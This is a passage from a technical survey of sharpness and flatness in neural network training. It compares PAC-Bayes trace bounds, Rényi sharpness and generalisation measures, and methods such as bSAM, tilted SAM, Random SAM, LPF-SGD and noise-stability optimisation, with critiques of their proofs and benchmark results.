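PAC-Bayes bounds don't have to use the trace either. It appears when the noise is equally large in every direction, and other posteriors lead to other measures. In *Rényi Sharpness*, Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025) spread the posterior for one layer evenly over an ellipsoid that is narrow in directions where the loss curves steeply. For a quadratic loss, the average rise in loss over this ellipsoid is the same whatever the Hessian. Curvature affects the bound through the divergence instead, because the ellipsoid is smaller when the loss is steeper. Their bound uses a measure of how unevenly curvature is distributed among the eigenvalues.

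### A fine-tuning bound that contains the trace

Zhang, Li and Ju, whose test of the trace formula came up earlier, prove a bound for fine-tuning, where the pretrained weights make a natural centre for the prior. Let $r$ be the greatest distance that fine-tuning can move the weights, $C$ the highest possible loss, and $\alpha$ an upper limit on the trace of the Hessian. Then, with high probability and for small $\varepsilon > 0$,

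$$L_{\mathcal D}(w) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,L(w) + (1+\varepsilon)\sqrt{\frac{C\alpha r^2}{n}} + O\!\left(n^{-3/4}\ln\tfrac1\delta\right).$$

The proof starts from a different PAC-Bayes inequality, in which the divergence appears without a square root. For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L_{\mathcal D}] \le \frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_Q[L] + \frac{C\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta\big)}{2\beta(1-\beta)n}.$$

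The next step is to expand both averaged losses to second order. Each expansion contains $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}$ times a trace, one for new data and one for the training data. The two traces are close when $n$ is large, so they mostly cancel, leaving at most $\tfrac{\sigma^2(1-\beta)\alpha}{2\beta}$. The divergence is at most $r^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so its term shrinks as the noise grows. When $\sigma$ is chosen to balance this term against the remainder from the traces, their sum is $\tfrac1\beta\sqrt{C\alpha r^2/(2n)}$, which has the order given in the theorem.

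Because the proof also expands the loss on new data, it reaches the noise-free network without assuming that noise is harmless, but it needs other assumptions. The loss must be bounded and twice differentiable, with a Hessian that changes gradually, which strictly speaking rules out the ReLU networks in the paper's experiments. $\alpha$ must also hold for every set of weights in the region and every possible example, including unseen ones. Taken literally, the theorem therefore gives every network in the region the same penalty, flat or sharp.

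From traces measured in fine-tuned networks, Zhang, Li and Ju conclude that the bound is non-vacuous and matches the scale of the gaps they observed. On CIFAR-10, they had 45,000 training images and a lowest trace of 1,728. As a rough check, setting $\alpha$ to that trace and $C$ to 1 gives a main term of about $0.2r$, which is below 1 if the weights move less than about 5. For a set of 1,396 retina images, where the lowest trace was 10,970, the same calculation limits the movement to about 0.36. The true $\alpha$ is a maximum, so these limits are generous. The remainder also has a hidden factor of $\sqrt d$. For a ResNet-34, with about 21 million weights, that factor is roughly 4,600, more than three times the number of retina images.

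The bound still gives a reason to lower the trace, but no reason to prefer one way of lowering it over another. Zhang, Li and Ju acknowledge that it applies equally to plain weight noise and to their own method, which uses each random draw with both signs. The bound can be used to compare the two methods only after measuring the curvature each one produces.

### Which kind of sharpness predicts generalisation?

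If the theory can't settle the choice between average and worst-case sharpness, experiments on trained networks might. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2020) evaluated more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks. Each measure's score is the share of network pairs it orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly, averaged over groups in which only one training setting varies. According to *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, average sharpness scored 0.360 and worst-case sharpness scored 0.398 when each was combined with the weight norm. Ignoring ties, that means they ordered 68% and 70% of pairs correctly. Removing the norm changed the scores little.

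Those results came from small image datasets. In 2023, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues studied modern architectures, comparing only networks of the same architecture. According to Zhang, Sun and Liu's summary, they found little or no correlation between adaptive worst-case sharpness and generalisation on larger datasets and models.

Zhang, Sun and Liu argue that both the trace and the top eigenvalue discard too much information about the Hessian. They divide each eigenvalue by the trace, so that the results sum to 1 like probabilities, and compute the Rényi entropy, which is highest when all the eigenvalues are equal. Their sharpness is the negative of this entropy. Of the two minima compared earlier, B, with 100 eigenvalues of 2, is less sharp by this measure than A, with a single eigenvalue of 100. But B's sharpness would be the same if every eigenvalue were 200, because the measure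 ignores the overall amount of curvature.

They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, optimiser and weight decay. Rényi sharpness correlated more strongly with the gap between training and test loss than the trace, a PAC-Bayes flatness measure, or the sharpness used by SAM and by adaptive SAM. However, the entropy has an adjustable order, and for each layer they plotted the order that correlated best. They searched similarly over radii for SAM's sharpness, but the trace has nothing to adjust, so the comparison somewhat favours the new measure. They did not include the top eigenvalue in the comparison.

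A measure that predicts generalisation well may not work equally well as a training penalty. Training with a version of Rényi sharpness gave accuracy only 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than adaptive SAM. The penalty used squared gradients in place of the Hessian, so this experiment tested a substitute that is easier to compute rather than the measure itself.

*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, by Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), gives the most direct comparison of the trace with the top eigenvalue. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay. They computed each measure from the original data and tested how well it ranked the networks by their drop in accuracy from the training images to each of three test sets: clean images, corrupted images and sequences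 of slightly perturbed images. The scores below use Jiang and colleagues' method, averaged over the three architectures.

| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 0.034 | 0.169 | 0.247 |
| Top eigenvalue | 0.025 | 0.171 | 0.241 |
| Rise in loss after one SAM step | 0.125 | 0.190 | 0.292 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | −0.150 | −0.138 | −0.181 |

The trace and the top eigenvalue predict generalisation about equally well, and on clean images both are weak predictors on average. Their scores there depend on which hyperparameter varied. The trace scored 0.32 when only the learning rate varied and −0.24 when only weight decay varied, and the top eigenvalue behaved almost identically. So when only weight decay varied, networks with more curvature tended to generalise better. Rescaling may be part of the reason, since weight decay shrinks the weights and can raise raw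 curvature without changing the function much.

The PAC-Bayes bound ranked more pairs incorrectly than correctly on all three test sets. A variant that accounts for the size of the weights scored exactly the same as the weight norm alone. Apparently the variant's complexity penalty determined the ranking and the noisy training error had no influence, as one would expect of a very loose bound.

Nakai and colleagues also used the measures to select one network from each of 26 groups, aiming for the smallest accuracy drop on the altered images. On a scale from 0 for the best possible choice to 1 for the worst, selecting by the rise after one SAM step scored 0.144. Selecting by the largest rise among several random perturbations, multiplied by the distance from the initial weights, scored 0.132. Accuracy on held-out clean images scored 0.178, and random choice scored 0.394. The differences among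 the first three are within the uncertainty. The researchers had also restricted the main analysis to networks with very low training loss, using a threshold they had not fixed in advance. A network that does badly on its training images has less accuracy to lose, so a small drop does not imply high accuracy.

In Bisla and colleagues' survey of ResNet-18 variants, the averaged loss followed the generalisation gap more closely than the trace did. This hints that the size of the perturbation matters too, since the trace describes only infinitesimal noise.

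*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* pairs each of four sharpness measures with each of four complexity measures. The sharpness measures are the trace and the top eigenvalue, each in an infinitesimal version and a version with larger perturbations, all scaled to the weights. For each pairing, the paper compares two networks only if one is both flatter and simpler than the other, and counts how often that network still has the larger generalisation gap. Larger perturbations often made the sharpness measures much more informative, and the infinitesimal versions could fail altogether. The perturbation scale typically mattered far more than the choice between the trace and the top eigenvalue.

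## Objectives between the average and the maximum

Some training objectives lie between the average and the maximum loss over weight perturbations, and some algorithms combine random noise with SAM's uphill step. Mixing the averaged loss with the ordinary loss is a different technique, used to fix RWP's noisy training.

### From an average to a penalised maximum

Möllenhoff and Khan (2022), in *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes*, start from the variational objective of Bayesian statistics. This is $\mathbb{E}_Q[L] + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, the sum of the expected training loss and the divergence from the prior, both of which also appear in the PAC-Bayes bound. Let $Q$ be a Gaussian with mean $w$ and fixed variance $\sigma^2$, and let $P$ be a Gaussian centred on zero with variance $1/\delta$. The terms that depend on $w$ are then

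$$L^{\mathrm{avg}}_\sigma(w) + \frac{\delta}{2}\|w\|_2^2,$$

which is the averaged objective plus an ordinary penalty on large weights. SAM's objective has the same form, with a maximum in place of the average.

The link between them is the Fenchel biconjugate, the tightest convex lower bound on a function. In one dimension, take a function $f(u)$ and a slope $v$. Among the straight lines of slope $v$ that never rise above the graph of $f$, the highest is $vu - f^*(v)$, where

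$$f^*(v) = \max_u\,[vu - f(u)]$$

is called the conjugate. The biconjugate $f^{**}(u)$ is the greatest height that any of these lines reaches at $u$:

$$f^{**}(u) = \max_v\,[vu - f^*(v)].$$

The horizontal line at height 0 touches the double well $(u^2-1)^2$ at both minima, so the biconjugate is 0 between $-1$ and $1$ and equals the original function elsewhere.

Möllenhoff and Khan apply this construction to the expected negative loss, treated as a function of the Gaussian. For a single weight $\theta$, they describe the Gaussian by its averages of $\theta$ and $\theta^2$. A linear function of these two numbers is the average of some quadratic in $\theta$, so the straight lines become quadratics whose average lies below that of $-L$ for every Gaussian. Because a Gaussian can be as narrow as one likes, such a quadratic must lie below $-L$ at every point. Turned upside down, it is a bowl that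 lies on or above the loss everywhere:

$$L(\theta) \le \frac{(\theta-m)^2}{2s^2} + M.$$

For a bowl with centre $m$ and width $s$, the smallest height $M$ that satisfies this is

$$M(m,s) = \max_\epsilon\left[L(m+\epsilon) - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2s^2}\right].$$

The relaxation replaces the expected loss with the lowest average of any quadratic function that is nowhere below the loss, so it is never below the expected loss. The resulting objective is a maximum over perturbations, with a quadratic penalty on their length instead of SAM's hard limit.

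The argument requires Gaussians of every variance. Möllenhoff and Khan note that it fails when the variance is fixed, as it is in plain RWP, so they first relax the objective over all variances and then fix $s$. This leaves $M(m,s)$ plus a penalty on large weights.

### Equal minimisers, different objectives

Möllenhoff and Khan's main theorem states that for every radius $\rho$ there is a width $s$ at which the penalised maximum has the same minimisers as the worst-case objective. The theorem assumes that the worst perturbation at the solution lies on the boundary of the ball of radius $\rho$. A local maximum of the loss inside the ball would violate this assumption, but they consider one unlikely because training puts the weights in a low, flat region. The matching width also depends on the solution, since $s^2$ equals $\rho$ divided by the length of the gradient at the perturbed weights.

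Having the same minimisers does not make the objectives equal. For the one-dimensional bowl $L = \tfrac12 a\theta^2$, the worst-case objective is $\tfrac12 a(|\theta|+\rho)^2$. The penalised maximum is

$$\frac{a\theta^2}{2(1-as^2)} \quad \text{if } s^2 < \frac1a,$$

and it is infinite for larger $s$. Both are lowest at $\theta = 0$. There the worst-case objective equals $\tfrac12 a\rho^2$, which grows with the curvature $a$, but the penalised maximum is zero for every curvature below $1/s^2$. With $s = 0.3$, it would treat bowls of curvature 1 and 10 as equally good and rule out one of curvature 12.

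The theorem's conclusion holds in this bowl, but its proof does not apply. The proof equates derivative conditions at a single worst perturbation, but at the bottom of the bowl, $\rho$ and $-\rho$ raise the loss equally.

The theorem also compares SAM's objective with the relaxation, not with the averaged objective itself, so it does not imply that training with Gaussian noise of some scale would lead to SAM's solution. Möllenhoff and Khan solved both the original and the relaxed Bayesian problem for a logistic regression with two weights and got very similar distributions. However, that loss is convex, so the result is weak evidence about deep networks.

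### Learning the variances

The relaxed objective can also be used to learn a separate variance for each weight. Möllenhoff and Khan's algorithm, Bayesian SAM (bSAM), works as follows:

1. Draw noisy weights from the current Gaussian and compute the gradient there.
2. Divide each component by that weight's precision, which is proportional to the inverse of its variance, and scale the result to get the uphill step.
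3. Add this step to the mean weights and compute a second gradient.
4. Use the second gradient to update the mean, again dividing by the precisions, and use the first to update the precisions.

Uncertain weights therefore move further in both steps. Like SAM, the method needs two backpropagations per update.

Möllenhoff and Khan compared it with SAM and with VOGN, a variational method that trains on the averaged loss with learned variances. The table shows the test accuracy of a small ResNet-20 trained without data augmentation. Later work applies variational training at much larger scale.

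| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 86.55 | 55.82 |
| VOGN | 87.30 | 59.83 |
| SAM | 87.49 | 58.58 |
| bSAM without the noise draw | 87.74 | 60.30 |
| bSAM | 88.72 | 62.64 |

The noise accounts for more than half of bSAM's lead over SAM on both datasets. This suggests that random and uphill perturbations can help when combined, but the methods also differ in how they scale their updates. bSAM and VOGN also average the predictions of 32 networks drawn from the learned distribution, while SAM uses one network. This averaging has little effect on accuracy, since bSAM's mean weights alone reached 88.34% on CIFAR-10, but it improves calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and its actual accuracy, cutting the calibration error from 0.054 to 0.017.

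Data augmentation narrowed bSAM's lead over SAM. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 reached 80.22% accuracy with bSAM and 78.74% with SAM, but a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 did slightly better with SAM (92.29% against 92.16%).

The theory also doesn't explain why splitting each batch of 128 into 16 parts, each with its own perturbation, helped bSAM. The split loosens the bound behind bSAM, but it raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 61.38% to 63.31%. SAM also improved, as the earlier m-sharpness experiments would suggest.

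### Exponential tilting

Li, Zhou and Bilmes (2024), in *Tilted Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, propose an objective that moves continuously from the average to the maximum:

$$L_t(w) = \frac1t\,\ln \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\!\left[e^{tL(w+\epsilon)}\right].$$

The exponential gives high losses extra weight, and the tilt $t \ge 0$ controls how much. As $t$ goes to 0 the formula becomes the averaged loss, and as $t$ grows it approaches the highest loss among the allowed perturbations.

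Suppose four equally likely perturbations give losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. At $t = 5$ the exponentials are 1.65, 1.65, 1.65 and 90.0. Their mean is 23.7, so the tilted loss is $\ln(23.7)/5 \approx 0.63$. Its gradient is a weighted mean of the gradients of the four losses, with weights proportional to the exponentials.

| Tilt $t$ | Tilted loss | Weight on the gradient where the loss is 0.9 |
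|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0.30 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 95% |
| 20 | 0.83 | nearly 100% |
| infinite (maximum) | 0.90 | 100% |

For small $t$, the tilted loss is approximately the mean loss plus $t/2$ times the variance of the loss over the perturbations. At a minimum with Hessian eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, Gaussian noise therefore gives the penalty

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\lambda_i + \frac{t\sigma^4}{4}\sum_i\lambda_i^2 + \dots$$

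The first term is the earlier trace penalty, and the second gives disproportionate weight to large eigenvalues. In the earlier example, minimum A has one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 of zero, and minimum B has 100 eigenvalues of 2. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the full penalty is lower at A when the tilt $t$ is below about 80, and lower at B when it is above that. At $t = 100$ the penalty at A becomes infinite, because Gaussian perturbations can be arbitrarily large. Li, Zhou and Bilmes avoid this by confining the perturbations to a ball.

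Tilting can also be written as a penalised maximum. *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) uses the relevant identity to reweight training examples, and for perturbations it becomes

$$L_t(w) = \max_Q\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim Q}[L(w+\epsilon)] - \frac1t\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\mu)\right\},$$

where $\mu$ is the original noise distribution. An adversary may choose any distribution of perturbations but pays for departing from random noise. In the example with four losses and $t = 5$, the adversary's best choice has a mean loss of 0.86 and a penalty of 0.22, which again leaves about 0.63. Möllenhoff and Khan's penalised maximum is a limiting case. It appears with Gaussian noise when $t$ grows and $\sigma$ shrinks so that $t\sigma^2$ stays equal to $s^2$.

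Li, Zhou and Bilmes argue that a moderate tilt is easier to optimise than the maximum, because their bound on how fast the gradient can change grows in proportion to the tilt $t$. They also conclude from a generalisation bound that some intermediate tilt is best. The proof of that bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies here only to weights chosen independently of the training data, so the bound does not cover a trained network.

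### Sampling the tilted gradient

Drawing random perturbations and weighting their gradients by $e^{tL}$ is a poor way to estimate the tilted gradient in high dimensions, because the draws have nearly the same loss. In the earlier million-weight example, when noise raises the loss by 0.5 on average, the standard deviation of that rise is only about 0.02. Even at $t = 20$, a draw one standard deviation above the mean gets just 1.5 times the weight of a typical draw. Li, Zhou and Bilmes found that ten such draws per update gave lower accuracy than their own sampler.

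The sampler is based on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a moving particle to draw from a chosen distribution, here one in which high losses are more likely. An exact version needs many gradients per sample and rejects some of the results. The algorithm instead uses one step and accepts every result, so each sample is a small random perturbation followed by a normalised uphill step. It takes three or five samples, computes a gradient at each, and weights these gradients according to the loss.

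As printed, the sampling step does not depend on $t$, which only affects how the sampled gradients are weighted at the end. Setting $t = 0$ therefore gives an equal mix of gradients from uphill points, not the gradient of the averaged objective. Li, Zhou and Bilmes acknowledge that a very large $t$ does not exactly recover SAM's algorithm. Their experiments with different values of $t$ therefore compare versions of one sampler rather than the exact average and maximum objectives.

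The measured losses also show a gap between the objectives and their approximations. A ResNet-18 trained with SAM on CIFAR-100 has a reported training loss of 0.22 under SAM's objective and 0.60 under the tilted one. A tilted loss cannot exceed the maximum over the same perturbations, so either the estimate for SAM's objective falls short of the true maximum or the two losses cover different neighbourhoods. The radii given in the paper do not settle which explanation is right, since the main text gives values from 0.05 to 0.2 and the appendix gives 20.

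Tilted SAM nevertheless produced flatter networks. The top Hessian eigenvalue was 342 after ordinary training, 233 after SAM and 141 after tilted SAM with $t = 20$. Tilted SAM also gave the lowest mean and variance of the loss under Gaussian noise.

### Starting the uphill step from a random point

Liu, Mai and colleagues (2022), in *Random Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, combine noise with SAM at almost no extra cost. Their method, Random SAM, adds filter-scaled Gaussian noise $\epsilon_0$ to the weights and computes the gradient $g$ there. It then combines the noise with the gradient and rescales the sum to length $\rho$:

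$$\hat\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\epsilon_0 + \lambda g}{\|\epsilon_0 + \lambda g\|_2}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The rest of the update is the same as SAM's.

Liu and colleagues present Random SAM, which starts its uphill step from noisy weights, as a better approximation to the maximum. They found that the gradient's direction changes less over a step with a noisy start, and they attribute this to the smoothness bound for averaged losses. But that bound applies to an average over many noise draws, and Random SAM uses only one. A single fixed draw shifts the loss surface without changing its smoothness. Liu and colleagues also show that a noisy start reaches a higher loss at large radii, but in that test they did not rescale the combined perturbation to length $\rho$, so the noisy version could move further from the original weights.

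The accuracy gains are clearer than this explanation. Liu and colleagues compared Random SAM with SAM and with LPF-SGD, Bisla and colleagues' averaging method. They trained networks with each method for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100.

| Network | SGD with momentum | LPF-SGD | SAM | Random SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.9 | 80.2 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 84.6 | 85.2 |

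On ImageNet, a vision transformer reached 80.7% accuracy with Random SAM, compared with 79.8% with SAM. With two kinds of strong data augmentation, the accuracies were 81.6% and 80.8%.

Random SAM therefore beat both an averaging method and SAM, but this does not show that averaging caused the gain, because Chen and Zhou also improved on SAM by searching more carefully for the maximum, without any noise.

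### Comparisons at equal compute

Tilted SAM with five samples needs ten backpropagations per update, five times as many as SAM. On CIFAR-100 it took 333 minutes, while SAM took 65. Li, Zhou and Bilmes therefore also ran SAM and Random SAM for about as long as tilted SAM. In the table below, only the first column of results used the shorter time.

| Dataset and network | SAM | SAM, run longer | Random SAM | Tilted SAM |
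|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.52 | 77.40 | 77.35 | 77.78 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 78.44 | 80.22 | 79.02 | 80.85 |
| CIFAR-100 with 20% of labels replaced, ResNet-18 | 69.00 | 69.20 | 69.31 | 69.98 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 72.43 | 73.24 | 73.57 | 73.55 |

On the two ordinary CIFAR-100 tasks, running SAM for longer produced about 70% of tilted SAM's apparent gain over SAM. Tilted SAM still beat the longer SAM run in all eight image comparisons in the paper, usually by less than a point, while random SAM beat the longer run in only four.

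These runs used a constant learning rate, and ordinary training of the ResNet-18 reached only 71.39% on CIFAR-100. Other experiments with the same kind of network reached about 78%, so the gains might be smaller with better-tuned training.

None of these comparisons shows an intermediate objective beating both extremes at equal compute. Li, Zhou and Bilmes matched the running time of SAM but did not include a separate averaging method. Liu and colleagues included one but matched epochs, even though each SAM update needs twice as many backpropagations as an SGD update. Möllenhoff and Khan compared bSAM with both VOGN and SAM, but the three methods differ in their update rules and in how they make predictions. The results do support adding noise to SAM's uphill step, at least on these image tasks.

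## Why a single random draw trains poorly, and the repairs

Plain RWP estimates the gradient of the averaged objective from one random weight perturbation per step. The estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate can be far off. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) describes the method as having "failed to show consistent generalization benefit". Several repairs reduce the noise in the update while keeping the averaged objective, or something close to it.

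### The gradient at noisy weights

The expansion used earlier for SAM's uphill step also applies to random noise:

$$\nabla L(w+\epsilon) \approx \nabla L(w) + H\epsilon + \tfrac12\,\nabla\big(\epsilon^\top H\epsilon\big),$$

where the last derivative holds $\epsilon$ fixed. The first term is the ordinary gradient. The middle term, $H\epsilon$, averages to zero. The last term averages to $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$, and it is the only one that steers the weights towards a lower trace.

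The middle term is usually much larger than the last. Along an eigenvector with curvature $\lambda_i$, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the Hessian multiplies it by $\lambda_i$, so the mean squared length of $H\epsilon$ is $\sigma^2\sum_i\lambda_i^2$. In the earlier million-weight example, the ten eigenvalues of 100 contribute 100,000 to the sum, and the 999,990 eigenvalues of 0.01 contribute about 100. At $\sigma = 0.0095$, the middle term, $H\epsilon$, has a length of about 3.

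The length of the useful term depends on how fast the trace changes as the weights move. If moving a unit distance in the best direction would lower the trace by 1,000, about 9% of its value, the useful term has length 0.045 and the random term is 67 times as long. Smaller noise increases this ratio, because the random term shrinks in proportion to $\sigma$ and the useful term in proportion to $\sigma^2$.

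Almost all of this randomness lies in the ten sharp directions, where the ordinary gradient pulls the weights back, so they jitter across the valley instead of drifting away. For a quadratic loss with curvature $\lambda$ and learning rate $\eta$, the variance of the jitter settles at $\sigma^2\,\eta\lambda/(2-\eta\lambda)$. In the example, the jitter adds 0.002 to the training loss at a learning rate of 0.001, about 0.045 at 0.01, and 0.86 at 0.019. Lowering the learning rate late in training removes most of this added loss. In the nearly flat directions, the random term has a length of about 0.095, still twice that of the useful term.

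The size of the middle term alone can't explain why RWP often does worse than SAM, because SAM's update contains a similar term, $\rho Hu$, which can reach a length of 10 in the same example at $\rho = 0.1$. But in full-batch SAM that term eventually acts almost entirely across the valley, as described earlier, so it adds little randomness to movement along the floor.

### What the convergence bounds say

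Li and colleagues describe the problem as a trade-off. RWP needs large noise to improve generalisation, but large noise keeps training from converging. They prove a bound for RWP with learning rate $\eta_0/\sqrt t$ at step $t$, assuming that the curvature never exceeds $\beta$ and that minibatch gradients have variance at most $V$. If $L^*$ is the lowest possible training loss, then after $T$ steps

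$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla L(w_t)\|_2^2 \le \frac{2\big(L(w_0)-L^*\big)}{\eta_0\sqrt T} + \big(2\beta V+\beta^3\sigma^2 d\big)\,\eta_0\,\frac{\ln T}{\sqrt T} + 2\beta^2\sigma^2 d.$$

The first two terms vanish with longer training. The last is a floor that grows with $\sigma^2 d$, the squared length of the noise.

The floor is much too high to describe the million-weight example. With $\beta = 100$ and $\sigma = 0.0095$ it is about 1.8 million, which would allow a gradient of length 1,300. The bound is loose partly because it treats every direction as if it had the top curvature, and partly because the proof bounds the noise's average effect on the gradient by its typical effect in a single draw. For smooth losses the average effect is approximately the trace term, whose squared length in the example is 0.002.

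More draws would not remove the floor either. The bound applies to the gradient of the ordinary loss, which need not be zero where the averaged loss is lowest, so some of the floor comes from choosing a different objective. The error from drawing only once per step appears in the middle term of the bound, which does vanish.

A convergence bound from Zhang and colleagues, whose fine-tuning bound came up earlier, tracks the gradient of the averaged loss instead. It applies to a method that uses $k$ pairs of noisy gradients per step. If the averaged loss starts at most $D$ above its minimum, then at a randomly chosen step

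$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla L^{\mathrm{avg}}_\sigma(w_t)\|_2^2 \le \sqrt{\frac{2\beta D\,(V+\beta^2\sigma^2 d)}{kT}} + \frac{2\beta D}{T}.$$

This bound has no floor. Large noise slows training, but more steps or more draws can make up for it.

### When the noise itself helps

The random term can also push training towards flatter regions. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate $\eta$ is unstable where the top eigenvalue exceeds $2/\eta$, because each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. In deep networks the top eigenvalue tends to rise during training until it hovers around this threshold, a regime called the edge of stability.

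*Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* shows that weight noise lowers the threshold. For a single weight at distance $x$ from the minimum of a quadratic with curvature $\lambda$, a step with $N$ noise draws lowers the expected loss only if

$$\lambda < \frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2/(Nx^2)}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent is stable at curvatures up to 200. At a distance equal to the noise scale, this limit falls to 160 with four draws and 100 with one. Fewer draws and larger noise both make it harder to stay in sharp regions.

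The paper tests this on CIFAR-10 with full-batch training of a simple multilayer network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer. Training with weight noise reached a lower top eigenvalue and higher test accuracy than gradient descent on all three. In the multilayer network, the top eigenvalue stayed near the value the theory predicts. The averaged objective cannot explain this mechanism, because averaging leaves the curvature of a quadratic unchanged. If plain RWP improves a network, some of the improvement may come from its sampling noise.

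### Several draws from one minibatch

LPF-SGD, the method of Bisla and colleagues, averages over several draws without processing more data. At each step it does the following:

1. Split the minibatch into $M$ equal parts.
2. Draw separate noise for each part, scaled to the norm of each filter.
3. Compute one gradient per part at its own noisy weights.
4. Average the $M$ gradients and update the original weights.

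The noise scale also rises during training along a cosine curve, on the argument that reaching a flat region matters more towards the end. If $\gamma_0$ is the starting value of the parameter that sets the noise scale and $\alpha$ the total relative increase, its value at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$\gamma_t = \gamma_0\left[1+\frac\alpha2\left(1-\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)\right].$$

Splitting the batch among $M$ draws reduces the random term by less than a factor of $M$. If every part of the minibatch had the same Hessian, the term would shrink by a factor of $\sqrt M$, from 3 to about 1.1 with eight draws. If instead the examples had perpendicular gradients and each example's loss curved in only one direction, one shared draw would already give each example independent noise, and splitting the batch would change nothing. Real minibatches should lie between these cases.

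Splitting the batch leaves the amount of arithmetic about the same as for SGD, but graphics processors handle small batches less efficiently. For a 16-layer WideResNet, an SGD step took 0.100 seconds and a SAM step took 0.202. An LPF-SGD step took 0.115 seconds with two parts and 0.196 with eight, which is only slightly faster than SAM.

LPF-SGD did best in training without data augmentation, where overfitting is strongest. The table gives the percentage validation error for some of these runs.

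| Dataset and network | SGD | SAM | LPF-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 11.5 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 38.3 | 36.2 | 30.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 32.7 | 30.7 | 29.9 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 64.1 | 63.1 | 59.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 36.5 | 35.9 | 35.4 |

Augmentation shrank the differences. In 15 comparisons on CIFAR-100, using five larger networks and three augmentation schemes, LPF-SGD had a lower error than SAM in 12, by at most 0.6 points, and the same error in three. On CIFAR-10, each method did better in some comparisons. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs, described earlier, SAM beat LPF-SGD on all three networks. Its lead was two points on the 28-layer WideResNet, where Bisla and colleagues found the two methods tied under two of the three schemes. Differences in training set-up evidently matter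 as much as the choice of method.

Bisla and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a smaller generalisation gap. A smoother loss makes SGD less sensitive to replacing one training example, and an algorithm with low sensitivity has a small gap. The upper bound on the gap after 100,000 steps is about 0.69 times that for SGD, using their smoothness bound with a Lipschitz constant of 1, a curvature limit of 100, noise of scale 0.05 and a learning rate of at most $1/t$. But this compares two upper bounds, and the one for LPF-SGD applies to the gap in the averaged loss. The LPF-SGD bound also doesn't include the number of draws, so it supports the objective but gives no reason to split the batch.

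Evidence is mixed on whether to increase the noise during training. Zhang and colleagues found no significant gain over constant noise from raising it either linearly or exponentially, but *Incorruptible Neural Networks* reports that ramping up the perturbation improves convergence. The best shape for the noise is also unsettled. *Uniform Sampling from High-dimensional Spectral Norm Balls* (2026) proposes limiting how far each layer's noise matrix can stretch a vector.

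### Pairing each draw with its mirror image

Noise stability optimisation (NSO), from Zhang and colleagues, removes the random term exactly. It draws noise $u$, computes the gradient at both $w+u$ and $w-u$, and averages the two:

$$\tfrac12\big[\nabla L(w+u)+\nabla L(w-u)\big] \approx \nabla L(w) + \tfrac12\nabla\big(u^\top Hu\big).$$

The terms $Hu$ and $-Hu$ cancel, as they did for the mirrored pair in the elongated bowl. In a network, some randomness remains in the last term, but its size is proportional to $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$. The two $Hu$ terms cancel completely only if both gradients use the same minibatch, since different minibatches have different Hessians.

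NSO needs two backpropagations per step, as SAM does. Two independent draws would cost the same and shorten the random term by only 29%.

Zhang and colleagues first tested plain noise while fine-tuning a ResNet-34 on three image tasks, with the same noise scale for every weight. Plain noise improved on SGD by 0.3 to 0.6 points, which was within or close to the variation between runs, while the paired version improved on SGD by much more.

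| Test accuracy, % | Aircraft types | Indoor scenes | Retinal disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 59.8 | 76.0 | 61.7 |
| One Gaussian draw | 60.4 | 76.3 | 62.3 |
| Gaussian pair (NSO) | 62.3 | 77.4 | 66.6 |

Uniform and Laplace noise gave similar results to Gaussian noise, but training with binomial noise failed, reaching only 11% accuracy on both the aircraft and the indoor scenes. The trace formula cannot explain this difference if the binomial noise had mean zero and the same variance as the others, because to second order only the variance matters.

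Zhang and colleagues report that the mirrored pair improved accuracy by an average of 3.6% compared with two independent draws, using the same amount of computation. This may be a relative figure, since NSO leads a single draw in the table above by an average of 2.4 points, a relative gain of 3.7%. Pairing also left the trace 10.6% lower at the end of training. Using two pairs per step raised accuracy by another 1.2% on average but doubled the computation.

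Pairing gave flatter solutions here, even though in a quadratic bowl it cancels the noise that lowers the stability threshold, and so should also remove that noise's flattening effect. For fine-tuning, a better estimate of the trace penalty seems to have mattered more than losing this effect.

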